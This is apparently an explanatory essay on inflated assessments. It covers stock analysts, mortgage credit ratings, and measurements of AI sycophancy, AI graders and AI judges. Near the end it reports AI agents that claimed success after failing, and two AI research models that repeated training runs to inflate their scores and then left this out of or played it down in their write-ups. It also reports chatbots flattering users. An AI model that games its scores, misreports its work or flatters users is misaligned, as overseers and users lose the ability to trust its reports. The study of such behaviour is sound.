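When an analyst cut a share from "strong buy" to "buy", large traders sold (−0.08) but small traders bought (+0.05). When an analyst raised a share to "buy", both groups bought. The large traders' lack of overall response to "buy" in the table is therefore an average of selling after downgrades and buying after upgrades. They may seem to subtract a step from ratings partly because they pay close attention to whether the analyst has become more or less positive.

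The more small traders bought after a recommendation, the worse the share did over the following year, while large traders' buying had almost no relation to later returns. Per dollar traded, large trades earned 4 to 5 percentage points a year more than small ones. *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts’ Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) reports a similar divergence in 50 cases in which regulators found that analysts had misled the public, with institutions cutting their holdings while the misleading advice was in circulation.

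This correction was relatively easy because the scale had only five steps and websites such as Yahoo Finance displayed the ratings, so investors could see that sell ratings were rare.

### Did analysts believe their own ratings?

Analysts might have been sincerely too optimistic, since an analyst who picks the companies he likes best will tend to pick those he overrates. Readers should subtract the same amount whether the optimism is sincere or calculated, but the models of communication suggest that a calculating evaluator will respond if readers start to discount, whereas a sincere one has no reason to.

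Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, separated the two explanations by comparing analysts' stock ratings with their earnings forecasts. A sincerely optimistic analyst should be optimistic in both. An analyst who is trying to please a company's managers should give it a high rating but a low forecast, because managers like to announce earnings that beat expectations.

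The researchers compared each analyst's rating and forecast for the same share with the average of other analysts, using forecasts from the last 80 days before the company's annual results. Among affiliated analysts, those with the most flattering ratings had the most pessimistic forecasts. When the rating was one standard deviation more generous, the forecast's typical shortfall below the average grew by 58%. Unaffiliated analysts showed no clear relation. The pattern also held among analysts who were affiliated with only some of the companies they covered, so differences between the people who work at different kinds of firm can't fully explain it.

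There is fairly good evidence that affiliated analysts flatter companies deliberately, although the key result isn't overwhelming, since chance alone would produce a relation this negative between ratings and forecasts about 3% of the time. The test can't rule out deliberate flattery by unaffiliated analysts. An analyst's real opinion of a company pushes the rating and the forecast in the same direction, which could hide a moderate amount of it.

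Affiliated analysts inflated their ratings partly by delaying downgrades. They kept a "strong buy" in place 81 days longer than unaffiliated analysts before lowering it, but updated their forecasts about as quickly. Their next rating no longer contradicted their forecast. A reader who compared an analyst's rating and forecast could have spotted the inflation without knowing anything about the bank's business.

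Small traders bought after a forecast changed, whether it had gone up or down, while large traders followed the direction of the change. Inflating a rating therefore had little downside for the analyst, because it drew in small traders and pleased managers, and large traders could correct for it. This resembles the model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, in which the audience includes both naive and sophisticated readers.

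Analysts who inflated their ratings also tended to keep doing so. Malmendier and Shanthikumar built two measures of whether a rating was more optimistic than the analyst's own forecasts justified. Analysts who had inflated a share's rating did so again the next time in 84% to 89% of cases. Those who had not inflated it did so the next time in 50% of cases on one measure and 9% on the other. A reader who kept records could have learned which analysts to discount. The measures are rough, though, because they count a rating as inflated even if it was only slightly more optimistic than the forecasts justified.

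### Naivety or attention?

*When Security Analysts Talk, Who Listens?* (Mikhail, Walther and Willis, 2007) also compared large and small traders and found much the same. Large traders responded more than small traders to the size of an analyst's change to a rating or forecast, and they made money on these trades. Small traders didn't fully account for analysts' incentives, and they lost money.

The two studies disagree about what small traders did after bad news. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that they sold after a "sell" recommendation, but Mikhail and colleagues found that they were on average net buyers after a recommendation changed, whatever the new rating. This may be because Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured buying against each share's usual level, so small traders who bought less than usual would count as selling even if they were still net buyers.

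The disagreement matters because someone who buys after a "sell" recommendation is not taking the analyst literally, but she may have bought only because she noticed the company in the news. Individuals rarely bet against shares, so when a company catches their attention, they mainly consider buying it. If attention drives small traders, we can learn little from their purchases about whether they believe the analyst.

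Malmendier and Shanthikumar's own figures give some support to the idea that small traders buy whatever is in the news. After "hold", "buy" and "strong buy", the small traders' figure exceeded the large traders' by a similar amount each time (0.10 to 0.13), as a general urge to buy would predict. But the same gap should appear after "sell" and "strong sell", and the two groups reacted almost identically to those. Attention alone therefore can't explain all of the small traders' behaviour.

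Trades of up to $5,000 showed extra buying after a "hold" (+0.07) and no selling after a "sell" or "strong sell", which suggests that many of these traders hardly took in the rating. Trades between $5,000 and $20,000 fit a literal reading of the ratings much more closely. The "small trader" in the table may therefore include both people who believed the rating and people who hardly took it in. Neither group discounted the ratings well enough to avoid buying too much.

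Small traders may also have been unaware of analysts' business ties. It took effort to find out whether a bank had underwritten a particular company, and the company's press release would name the lead bank but not the others. This could explain why small traders treated affiliated and unaffiliated analysts alike, but not why they failed to discount all analysts' ratings, since the bias was general and the shortage of "sell" ratings was visible.

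Small investors could also have avoided the problem by relying on independent brokerages. Of the 382 brokerages in the data, 105 never underwrote any shares, and such firms often advertised their independence. Their positive ratings were close to accurate, with a one-year shortfall of 0.2 points, compared with 3.7 for all unaffiliated analysts and 18.2 for affiliated ones. Yet small investors appear to have responded less to the independent firms than to the rest. This result is only marginally significant, but it held for "strong buy" ratings among larger brokerages, which small investors were more likely to have heard of.

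Small traders did change their behaviour after the analyst scandals of 2001 and 2002, when the press reported that a star analyst at Merrill Lynch had privately called shares he was recommending "crap". From May 2002, small traders began to sell after a "hold" and to buy after a "buy" from an independent firm. Malmendier and Shanthikumar take this as a sign that people began to discount recommendations once they had seen stark evidence of the bias. This is suggestive at best, because regulators were forcing changes on the industry in the same months and analysts were issuing more "sell" ratings than before.

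### Large traders' other information

Large traders may have ignored a "buy" because they already knew the information in it, not because they distrusted it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked for trading ahead of recommendations and found little. Large trades peaked on the day of the recommendation, and large traders' buying and selling in the week before didn't predict the rating. But other researchers examined the records of a sample of institutions and found that they bought shortly before an analyst's first "buy" or "strong buy" on a company, apparently after a tip-off.

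The muted response to good ratings may therefore come partly from advance knowledge of the news. Advance knowledge explains the response to "hold" less well, because a trader who had already acted on the news would have no reason to sell when the analyst published the rating, unless she took "hold" as a bad sign. It also doesn't readily explain why the same institutions bought after a "strong buy" from an unaffiliated analyst but not after one from an affiliated analyst.

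### How good is trade size as a proxy?

All these results depend on the assumption that small trades come from individuals, which seems reasonable for the 1990s. The cutoffs came from a sample of trades from 1990 and 1991 in which researchers knew who the traders were. *Do Noise Traders Move Markets?* (Barber, Odean and Zhu, 2005) found that the balance of buying and selling in small trades from 1983 to 2001 matched the recorded trades of individual investors well. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's check against institutions' reported holdings gave weaker support. Holdings rose when large traders were buying and fell when small traders were buying, as expected, but the correlations were only about 0.1.

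Random sorting errors would make the two groups look more alike, so they would tend to hide a gap between large and small traders rather than create one. A false gap would require a more specific pattern, such as institutions splitting their purchases into small orders when an affiliated analyst made the recommendation. But the average large trade was similar in both cases, at about $210,000 for affiliated recommendations and $217,000 for unaffiliated ones.

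The proxy stopped working soon afterwards, when institutions began using algorithms to break large orders into many small ones. Malmendier and Shanthikumar date the start of its decline to the early 2000s, which is another reason to be cautious about the change in small traders' behaviour in 2002. Researchers can't use the same method to repeat the original study on today's data.

### Studies that identify individual investors directly

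Later researchers have identified individuals' trades in other ways, and their results are more favorable to individual investors. Eric Kelley and Paul Tetlock obtained actual retail orders from 2003 to 2007. According to Columbia Business School, prices tended to rise in the month after these investors bought and fall in the month after they sold.

*Retail Investors and Analysts* (McLean, Pontiff and Reilly, 2020) examines how individuals trade after analysts change their recommendations. American brokers often fill individuals' orders at a fraction of a cent better than the quoted price. Researchers can use these fractions to identify many of the trades, though they miss many others and mistake some purchases for sales, or the reverse. Between October 2006 and 2019, individuals bought more after an analyst raised a recommendation and less after an analyst lowered one. They responded two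 to almost five times as strongly to analysts on an annual list of stars as to other analysts. Their trades also performed better when they agreed with the change in recommendation.

McLean and colleagues contrast this result with both 2007 studies and suggest that the analyst reforms of 2002 and 2003 may explain the difference. But their test is different because it measured reactions to changes in ratings, which a constant bias doesn't affect. If an analyst rates every share one step too high, a move from "hold" to "buy" is still good news about the company. An investor can profit by following such moves without discounting anything, and small traders in the 1990s also bought more eagerly after upgrades than after downgrades. The newer result shows that individuals can use analysts' information, but it doesn't establish whether they now read a long-standing "buy" as a "hold".

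One pattern from the older data persisted in the newer data. Individuals bought after analysts changed their earnings forecasts, whichever way the forecasts moved, and they bought more after cuts than after increases. They followed the direction of the change only when it came from a star analyst. Individuals seem to cope better when an analyst tells them what to do than when they have to work out what a forecast change implies.

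In *Whose money is smart?*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021) identified traders directly from Shanghai Stock Exchange account records. Institutions bought after "strong buy" and "buy" recommendations and sold after "hold" and "sell". They discounted a "hold", as large traders in New York had, but took a "buy" literally. The 2016 working-paper version reports that individuals traded in the opposite direction. This confirms a gap between the two groups, but it isn't evidence that individuals believed the analysts, since someone who sells after a "buy" is not taking it literally. The opposite trading is also partly arithmetic, because when institutions are net buyers, other investors have to be net sellers.

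The gap between professionals and amateurs thus appears again in Shanghai, but the American evidence since 2003 no longer supports treating all individuals as naive. Differences among individuals may matter as much as that gap. *Heterogeneous Retail Investors and their Trading Behavior* (Glover, 2026) compared individuals' orders of 100 to 1,000 shares with those of ten shares or fewer. It examined how investors in both groups responded to the same company announcements, not to analysts' ratings. Those placing the larger orders bought on good news and sold on bad news, while those placing the tiny orders did the reverse. But prices adjusted so quickly that even the larger orders mostly came too late, and both groups lost money after trading costs.

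## Did bond markets see through inflated credit ratings?

Most buyers of mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis were professionals, such as banks, insurers and pension funds. They had as much reason as large stock traders to discount a flattering assessment, and the sellers openly paid for the ratings. The buyers discounted some ratings more than others, but probably not by enough.

### How risky mortgages became AAA bonds

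To create a mortgage-backed security, a lender or investment bank (the issuer) puts thousands of home loans into a pool and sells bonds that pay out from the borrowers' repayments. The bonds come in layers, or tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche absorbs the losses until it is wiped out, and then the next one up does. Suppose a pool holds $1 billion of mortgages and the top tranche is worth $850 million. Its owners lose nothing unless the pool loses more than $150 million, so their bonds can be much safer than the loans behind them.

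To rate such a deal, an agency simulates many possible paths of house prices and interest rates and estimates the pool's losses on each. It then works out how large a cushion of lower tranches the top tranche needs to justify an AAA rating. The rating is inflated if the cushion is too small. If the pool in the example needs a cushion of 25% and the agency accepts 15%, an extra $100 million of bonds is rated AAA. The issuer gains because it can pay less interest on AAA bonds.

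*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) examined 3,144 mortgage deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of those backed by subprime loans (to borrowers with poor credit) or Alt-A loans (to borrowers with better credit but often little proof of income). On average, 82% of a subprime deal and 93% of an Alt-A deal was rated AAA, compared with about 1% of corporate bonds. The rating agencies later downgraded the securities issued from 2005 onwards by an average of 3 to 10 steps, depending on the year of issue, on a scale of about 22.

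A thick enough cushion can make the top tranche safe, so a large AAA share doesn't prove that ratings were inflated. Ashcraft and colleagues estimated each pool's risk of default, using only data that was available when the agencies rated it, and compared that risk with the size of the cushion. From 2001 to 2004, the agencies became stricter. Between early 2005 and mid-2007, the loans became riskier but the cushions stayed about the same size, so the cushion for a given level of risk shrank by 13 percentage points in subprime deals and 3 points in Alt-A deals. These were large declines, since the average cushions were about 18% and 7%.

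The ratings still contained information, because pools for which the agencies had required thicker cushions generally had more defaults. But among pools with equal cushions, those that looked risky in the researchers' simple model did worse, as did those with many loans lacking proof of income. A buyer with loan data and a fairly basic statistical model could have improved on the ratings.

### What buyers charged large issuers

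The ten largest issuers sold between 55% and 68% of new deals each year, and at the peak Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating bonds built from pooled loans. A rating agency therefore had more to lose by displeasing a large issuer such as Countrywide than by displeasing a small one. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) tested whether large issuers got more generous ratings, especially in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, and whether buyers noticed.

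The main measure is the yield spread, the interest a bond pays above a benchmark such as the yield on a US government bond. If buyers think AAA means the same thing on every bond, they will accept the same spread on two otherwise similar AAA bonds. If they suspect that a large issuer's AAA bond really deserves an AA, they will demand extra interest to correct for the inflated rating, much as a user might subtract a point from an inflated AI score.

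The researchers collected spreads for more than 65,000 tranches issued from 2000 to 2006, about two-thirds of which had complete enough data to use. They adjusted for the rating and for features of the loans, the deal and the issuer. The table shows their estimates of how an issuer with 10% of the market compares with a very small one in a boom year such as 2006. The middle column instead uses changes in each issuer's market share over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between issuers.

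| Rating at issue | Extra yield spread, comparing different issuers | Extra yield spread, following the same issuers over time | Extra fall in price by April 2009, comparing different issuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 13% | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| Below AAA | 10% | 17% | 11 percentage points |

The average spread was 1.47 percentage points, so a 13% higher spread meant about 0.19 points of extra interest a year. He and colleagues found no significant difference between large and small issuers in quieter years. This fits the idea that buyers were responding to the agencies' incentives, since the agencies had the most to gain from pleasing large issuers during the boom.

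Buyers also reacted to other warning signs. Below AAA, spreads were about 7% higher when only one agency had rated the tranche than when all three had, and 10% higher when the agencies disagreed. On AAA tranches, spreads were about 10% higher when the deal had twice as many tranches, which suggests that buyers distrusted complicated deals.

Buyers may also demand a higher spread on a tranche whose rating is accurate. A rating from Standard & Poor's (S&P) mainly reflects the chance of default, not how much investors would lose or whether they would lose it in a general slump. Two tranches can both deserve an AAA and still differ in these respects, and buyers want more interest on a bond that is likely to default when their other investments are also losing money. The researchers' adjustments only partly account for these differences.

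### Was the discount large enough?

House prices then collapsed. By April 2009, the median price of tranches issued between 2004 and 2006 had fallen by 54% for large issuers and 37% for small ones. For AAA tranches alone, *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) reports a gap of 15 percentage points, which shrinks to about 10 after the adjustments shown in the table. The price data are less complete than the spread data, covering only 9,299 tranches, mostly from larger deals. The AAA gap also stops being statistically significant when the same issuers are followed over time.

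By a rough calculation, the buyers' discount was small. Repayment took 5.6 years on average, so an extra 0.19 percentage points of interest a year adds up to about 1% of the bond's value, while the extra fall in price was about 10%. The extra interest would have been fair compensation if buyers had put the chance of such a crash at about one in ten. It would have been too little if the chance was higher or if they particularly disliked losing money in a crash.

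He and colleagues also tested whether the initial spread already reflected the extra risk of large issuers' bonds. If it did, issuer size should not predict price falls among tranches with the same initial spread. But controlling for the spread hardly weakened the relation between issuer size and price falls for AAA tranches, and did not weaken it for lower-rated ones. Buyers seem to have known which bonds were riskier, but not how much riskier they were.

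Researchers disagree about whether buyers of AAA bonds could tell good ones from bad. Ashcraft and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Manuel Adelino in which the initial prices of the lower-ranking AAA bonds had no relation to their later performance. But Jie He and colleagues found that AAA bonds with higher initial spreads lost more, at least among those issued in the boom years.

If the agencies made an honest mistake, the buyers may have made one too. S&P's president said that the firm's assumptions drew on data going back to the Great Depression, but that the housing market fell far more steeply than it or almost anyone else had expected. If so, the buyers' discount may have been reasonable at the time. Large issuers' pools contained more loans from Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where house prices rose and then fell the most. Because thousands of bonds lost value in a single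 crash, their losses are weak evidence of how likely such a crash had seemed beforehand.

Surprise was only part of the explanation. Ashcraft and colleagues' model, which used only data from before each deal, predicted far fewer defaults among the last loans of the boom than occurred. But they also found the same weaknesses in ratings from each year since 2001, including years whose bonds the crisis hardly affected.

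The prices of April 2009 may also exaggerate how bad the AAA ratings were. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) tracked payments to investors on more than 143,000 securities through 2013. AAA securities had lost 2.3% on average. That is many times what an AAA security should lose, but an investor who believed the rating and held on would have earned roughly 2.4% to 3.3% a year, compared with the 3% to 4% that ten-year US government bonds yielded in 2008. Lower-rated securities did much worse, and some groups were nearly worthless. Ospina and Uhlig left out the bonds that banks made by repackaging lower tranches, on which other researchers found heavy losses.

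The evidence that buyers discounted too little is therefore strongest for tranches below AAA. For AAA tranches, the conclusion depends on whether the buyer could hold the bond, because a fund that had to sell in 2009 got the market price regardless of what the bond later paid.

### Shopping for the best rating

Issuers could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the ratings they liked. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies assess a bond, and each is equally likely to rate it correctly, one step too low or one step too high. If the issuer publishes only the best of the three ratings, the published rating will be two-thirds of a step too high on average. If the bond is harder to assess and the agencies' errors are two steps instead of one, the inflation doubles.

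A buyer who knows all this still can't make the right correction, because issuers didn't have to disclose which agencies they had approached. She sees a single rating, from which she should subtract nothing if the issuer asked only one agency and two-thirds of a step if it asked three.

Skreta and Veldkamp modelled this process formally in 2009. As Ashcraft and colleagues summarise the model, ratings shopping and inflation generally increase with an asset's complexity, meaning the uncertainty about its true value. Pools with many undocumented loans performed poorly, which fits this prediction because nobody could check the borrowers' stated incomes.

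In a model Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro published in 2012, the agencies can also be dishonest. An agency privately learns how good a security is and can overstate its quality to earn a fee, but it risks damaging its reputation if someone finds out. Ratings are more inflated when current fees are high relative to that damage, as they are in a boom. In this model, a buyer who had learned the right correction in 2002 would have corrected too little in 2006.

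*Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) found signs that issuers shopped for ratings and that buyers responded. Below AAA, tranches with a single rating lost more than those with several. Initial yields predicted losses on the single-rated tranches but not on the others, so buyers seem to have had useful information of their own about the bonds whose ratings they had most reason to doubt.

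Of the AAA tranches, 93% had two or three AAA ratings, and those ratings agreed 97% of the time. Having several ratings may have been less reassuring than it looked, because He and colleagues suspect that the agencies were catering to investors who could not buy a tranche without multiple AAA ratings.

### Rules that reward taking a rating literally

Many buyers had to follow rules based on the rating. Banks, brokers and insurers could hold less capital (their own money that they must keep to cover losses) if their bonds had high ratings, and pension funds often had limits on how much risk they could take.

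Suppose a rule requires a bank to hold $2 of capital for every $100 of AAA bonds and $8 for every $100 of BBB bonds. The bank's own analysts conclude that a certain AAA bond deserves a BBB rating. The bond pays slightly more interest than other AAA bonds, and the bank still needs only $2 of capital for every $100 it holds. The inflated rating is therefore a reason to buy the bond. A pension fund manager who wants a high return but is allowed to buy only highly rated bonds has a similar reason. Such buyers may recognize that a rating is inflated and still act as if they believed it.

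Evidence from the corporate bond market suggests that these rules affect prices. Ashcraft and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Kisgen and Strahan, which looked at bond prices after the SEC certified a smaller agency, DBRS, and its ratings began to count for regulatory purposes. The prices of bonds that DBRS had already rated moved towards its ratings. Investors could have read those ratings before the certification, so the price change most likely came from the ratings' new official status.

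This also makes the small discount in the mortgage market harder to interpret. Banks looking for the highest-yielding AAA bonds would push up those bonds' prices and so reduce their extra yield. A small extra yield can therefore mean either that buyers underestimated how inflated the ratings were or that they understood it and didn't mind.

### An experiment with inflated ratings

In real markets, researchers can't observe which ratings are inflated or what buyers would have done without them. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2025), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, avoided both problems by creating a small bond market in the laboratory. They recruited 445 students in Barcelona, who played 15 rounds in changing groups of five. In each round, every student had 100 units of play money and could keep it or lend it to a computer-run firm.

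The firm started with its own funds, a random number between −400 and 200, and added whatever the students lent. If the total was at least 300, it took on a low-risk project, which had a 90% chance of paying each lender 200. If the total was between 0 and 300, it took on a high-risk project, which had a 20% chance of paying each lender 200. If the total was below 0, it defaulted and the lenders lost everything. Each student received a private hint about the firm's own funds that was off by at most 30.

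About half of the students also saw a rating. Firms with funds of −31 or more got an A, which came with an estimated 90% chance of repayment. All others got a B, which came with an estimated 0% chance. The instructions explained this rule. The A could be inflated because it covered both strong firms and firms that needed a lot of support. For example, a firm with −20 needs four of the five students to lend to it. If only three do, it has 280 and takes on the high-risk project, so the true chance of repayment is 20%.

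Among firms good enough for an A, an average of 4.29 of the five students lent money when they saw the rating, compared with 3.96 without it. Among the weaker firms, a B reduced the average from 0.78 to 0.38. Students who saw an A slightly overestimated the firm's funds, but the larger effect was that they expected more of the group to lend, which made lending more attractive.

The extra lending made many of the inflated ratings accurate. Of the 297 firms with an A, 259 (87%) took on the low-risk project, compared with 237 of the 303 similar firms (78%) that had no rating. Across all firms, high-risk projects fell from 21% to 14% of the total, partly because students stopped lending to weak firms that got a B, and some of those firms defaulted instead.

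By these figures, an A-rated firm had about an 81% chance of repaying, not the advertised 90%. Lending 100 to an A-rated firm would have returned about 162 on average, so a student who believed the 90% figure was slightly too optimistic but still right to lend.

The *Online Appendix to Credit Ratings and Investments* (2026) describes another version of the experiment, run with 115 people to test whether the students had simply missed the inflation. The instructions stated explicitly that ratings could be inflated and that some A-rated firms might choose high-risk projects. Lending to A-rated firms did not fall, and on average 4.48 of the five participants lent to them. This isn't necessarily a failure to correct, because someone who knows that an A is inflated should still lend if they expect the others to.

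The benefit depended on lending improving the firm. Most assessments don't work this way. A student essay, for example, doesn't get better when more people believe its grade. The researchers also compared inflated ratings with no ratings, and they leave open whether accurate ratings would have done better still. The computer applied a fixed rule, whereas a real agency can lower its standards when business is good.

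### Relative and common inflation

The mortgage data are most useful for testing whether buyers noticed that some ratings were more inflated than others. Suppose AAA bonds from small issuers deserve a rating three steps lower, and those from large issuers deserve one four steps lower. A buyer who marks down only the large issuers' bonds, by one step, still overrates every bond by three steps. But in a comparison of yields between large and small issuers, she would seem to have corrected for all the inflation, because the three steps common to every bond cancel out.

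Something like this may have happened in 2006. Buyers demanded higher yields from large issuers, yet small issuers' bonds also lost more than a third of their value. The unexpected housing downturn and panic caused an unknown part of that loss.

Relative inflation was easier to detect because the clues were available when the bonds went on sale. Buyers could see the issuer's name, how many agencies had rated the bond and whether they agreed, and all of these affected the yield. Buyers could not detect inflation that the bonds shared by comparing one with another, so they needed a separate estimate of the risk or a record of how similar bonds had performed.

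Stock investors could see within a year how a recommended share had done. Mortgage losses take longer to appear, and rising house prices had kept early defaults low on the deals of 2003 to 2005, so the agencies' recent record looked good just as their standards were slipping. The problem was visible earlier in the loan data. In a model by Ashcraft and colleagues that used only information available at the time, expected defaults rose sharply for the deals of 2006 and 2007, while the cushions protecting the AAA tranches from losses hardly changed.

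## How inflated are AI assessments, and is the inflation regular enough to learn?

Large stock traders in the 1990s could correct most analyst ratings by reading the favourable ones a step lower. A similar rule would work for AI systems if they inflated their assessments by about the same amount regardless of who asked or what they were judging. Recent measurements suggest that users can often predict the direction of the bias, particularly when they ask a chatbot about their own choices, but rarely its size.

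### Advice on users' own choices

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest survey, testing 102 models from 17 companies in addition to the two in their experiment. They sent each model 60 opening messages, two for each of their 30 decisions. For the decision about sharing $3 with a stranger, for example, one message came from a user leaning towards giving a substantial amount and the other from a user leaning towards little or nothing. A separate model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

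Every decision appeared with both leanings, so if a chatbot gave both users the same arguments, half its arguments would support the user's leaning on average. All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and all of them also agreed with users and flattered them on average. These included the models behind the leading consumer chatbots of September 2026. Since 2024, the share of supporting arguments has changed by −0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. Making three of the models reason more or less before answering had little effect.

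The survey is weaker evidence about the size of the slant. Conlon and Schwardmann gave every model the same background instructions, written to imitate the style and sycophancy of products like ChatGPT, so a company's own chatbot may behave differently. They also counted replies as balanced when the rating model found no arguments on either side, which happened in about 27% of cases and pulls the averages towards 50%.

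The slant also depended on the topic. In the full conversations from the experiment, 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. The chatbot gave significantly more supporting than opposing arguments in 23 of the 30 decisions, and significantly more opposing arguments in one.

### Feedback on users' work and answers under pressure

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the feedback tests Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023 with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. Another model judged whether the feedback was more positive with or without an added sentence. The table leaves out ties, so a sentence that made no difference would score about 50%.

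| Sentence the user adds | More positive feedback, no special instructions | More positive feedback, model instructed to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" the work | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" the work | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" the work | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The direction is again highly predictable. But these figures show how often the feedback became more positive, not by how much, so a user can't tell from them how many points to subtract.

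Naveed and Fain also had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model's answers to factual questions and argue for a wrong answer. With no special instructions, the model ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% when its instructions put accuracy first and 8.7% when they put agreement first. Companies that build products on a model write such instructions, and users often can't see them. Testing the product with ordinary knowledge questions wouldn't reveal them either, because all versions of the model got 53% to 54% of those right.

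Different kinds of sycophancy didn't vary together. The version instructed to agree abandoned correct answers far more often than the model without special instructions, but it was no more likely to praise work that the user liked. Knowing how easily a chatbot abandons correct answers therefore doesn't tell a user how much it flatters her writing.

### Essays, peer reviews and business ideas

AI graders are often harsher than human graders. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 models with downloadable weights grade 1,000 essays by American school students on a scale from 1 to 6. Twelve of the models gave lower scores than the human graders on average. The models' average scores ranged from 0.49 points below the human average to 0.28 points above it, and even two DeepSeek models of the same generation differed by about 0.3 points. Rangel and Davalos conclude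 that earlier reports of harsh or lenient AI graders describe particular models, not AI grading in general.

All 18 models compressed the scale. Essays that people scored 1 averaged 2.15 from the models, and essays that people scored 6 averaged 4.00. Some of this would happen with a second human grader too, because an extreme score is partly luck. But a second person's scores would normally be about as spread out as the first's, and the typical model's scores were only 62% as spread out. Kimi-K2.6 compressed the scale even though its average bias was almost zero.

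The error also depended on the essay's length. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points higher than the human graders did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. A teacher could not correct both errors by adding or subtracting the same amount for every student.

Stronger models may agree with people more closely. On 50 of the essays, Claude Fable 5.1's agreement with the human scores was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Two human graders typically reach 0.745 on these essays. With so few essays, the model's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

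In studies of peer review, too, the direction of the bias depends on the model. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three AI reviewers with human ones on 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Gemini generally gave higher scores than the human reviewers, including comparatively high scores for some rejected papers. The OpenAI and Claude models scored rejected papers and ordinary accepted ones about as the human reviewers did, but scored papers chosen for talks lower than the humans did. All three models used a narrower range of scores than the human reviewers.

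Some AI reviewers give good and bad papers nearly the same scores. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers scored accepted ICLR papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones on average. The gap was 0.87 points for a GPT model and close to zero for Llama and Qwen models, whose scores were also inflated. The comparison favours the human reviewers because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted.

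*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting papers according to one human review and comparing the AI reviews with the remaining human ones. Reviews written entirely by AI were still more generous at every level of quality, and their scores hardly rose as the papers got better. This is close to pooling, so lowering all the scores wouldn't help a conference chair tell which papers were good.

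The right correction may also depend on whether a human or an AI wrote the paper. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. The researchers showed people the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had favoured the AI-written paper most. People preferred the human-written paper in 57% of judgements and the AI-written one in 33%. These were the most extreme pairs, so the disagreement is probably smaller in a typical pair.

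Users may have no agreed score to correct towards when an AI assesses business ideas. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, experts scored 300 product ideas, and their exact scores often showed almost no agreement.

### AI judging AI

Whether an AI system finished a task is usually less a matter of opinion. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones, such as editing files or using websites. Three people checked each record, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The human reviewers judged that 43% of the runs had succeeded. Sun and colleagues then had 27 AI judges assess each run.

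They measured leniency by the share of successful runs that a judge accepted and the share of failed runs that it caught. A lenient judge scores high on the first and low on the second. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successes but caught only 46.3% of the failures. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 91.1% of the successes and caught 88.9% of the failures.

These rates imply that a run accepted by Claude Opus 4.8 had about an 86% chance of being a real success, compared with 58% for one accepted by Qwen3-VL-30B. The chance also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only one run in ten succeeded, a run accepted by Claude Opus 4.8 would have about a 48% chance of being a real success. A developer therefore needs to know the agent's success rate to interpret the judge's verdicts, but she is usually using the judge to find out that rate.

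Across all judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, or about two to one among the strongest judges. Accepting an unfinished task accounted for two-thirds of all errors, and Sun and colleagues report that it was every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. This seems inconsistent with their own results for the strictest judge, whose reported rates imply that it rejected about 119 successful runs and accepted only about 45 failed ones. Their statement may cover only the seven judges whose errors they show in detail. Judges usually err by being too lenient, but a developer can't assume that every judge does.

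The judges relied heavily on the agent's account of what it had done. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while showing the judge a different selection of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. An agent that failed but reported success could therefore mislead the judge. On 284 especially difficult runs, including many such failures, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from about 90% to 70%, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every failure as a success. Taking a majority vote among several judges helped little because they tended to be wrong about the same runs.

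AI systems also overstate the results of their own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method devised by people, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

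Their write-ups suggested otherwise. Fable 5 and Sol had both repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. Both had recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many attempts there were, as is also true when bond issuers shop for ratings. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

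### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers refine chatbots partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. One possible signal is whether users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

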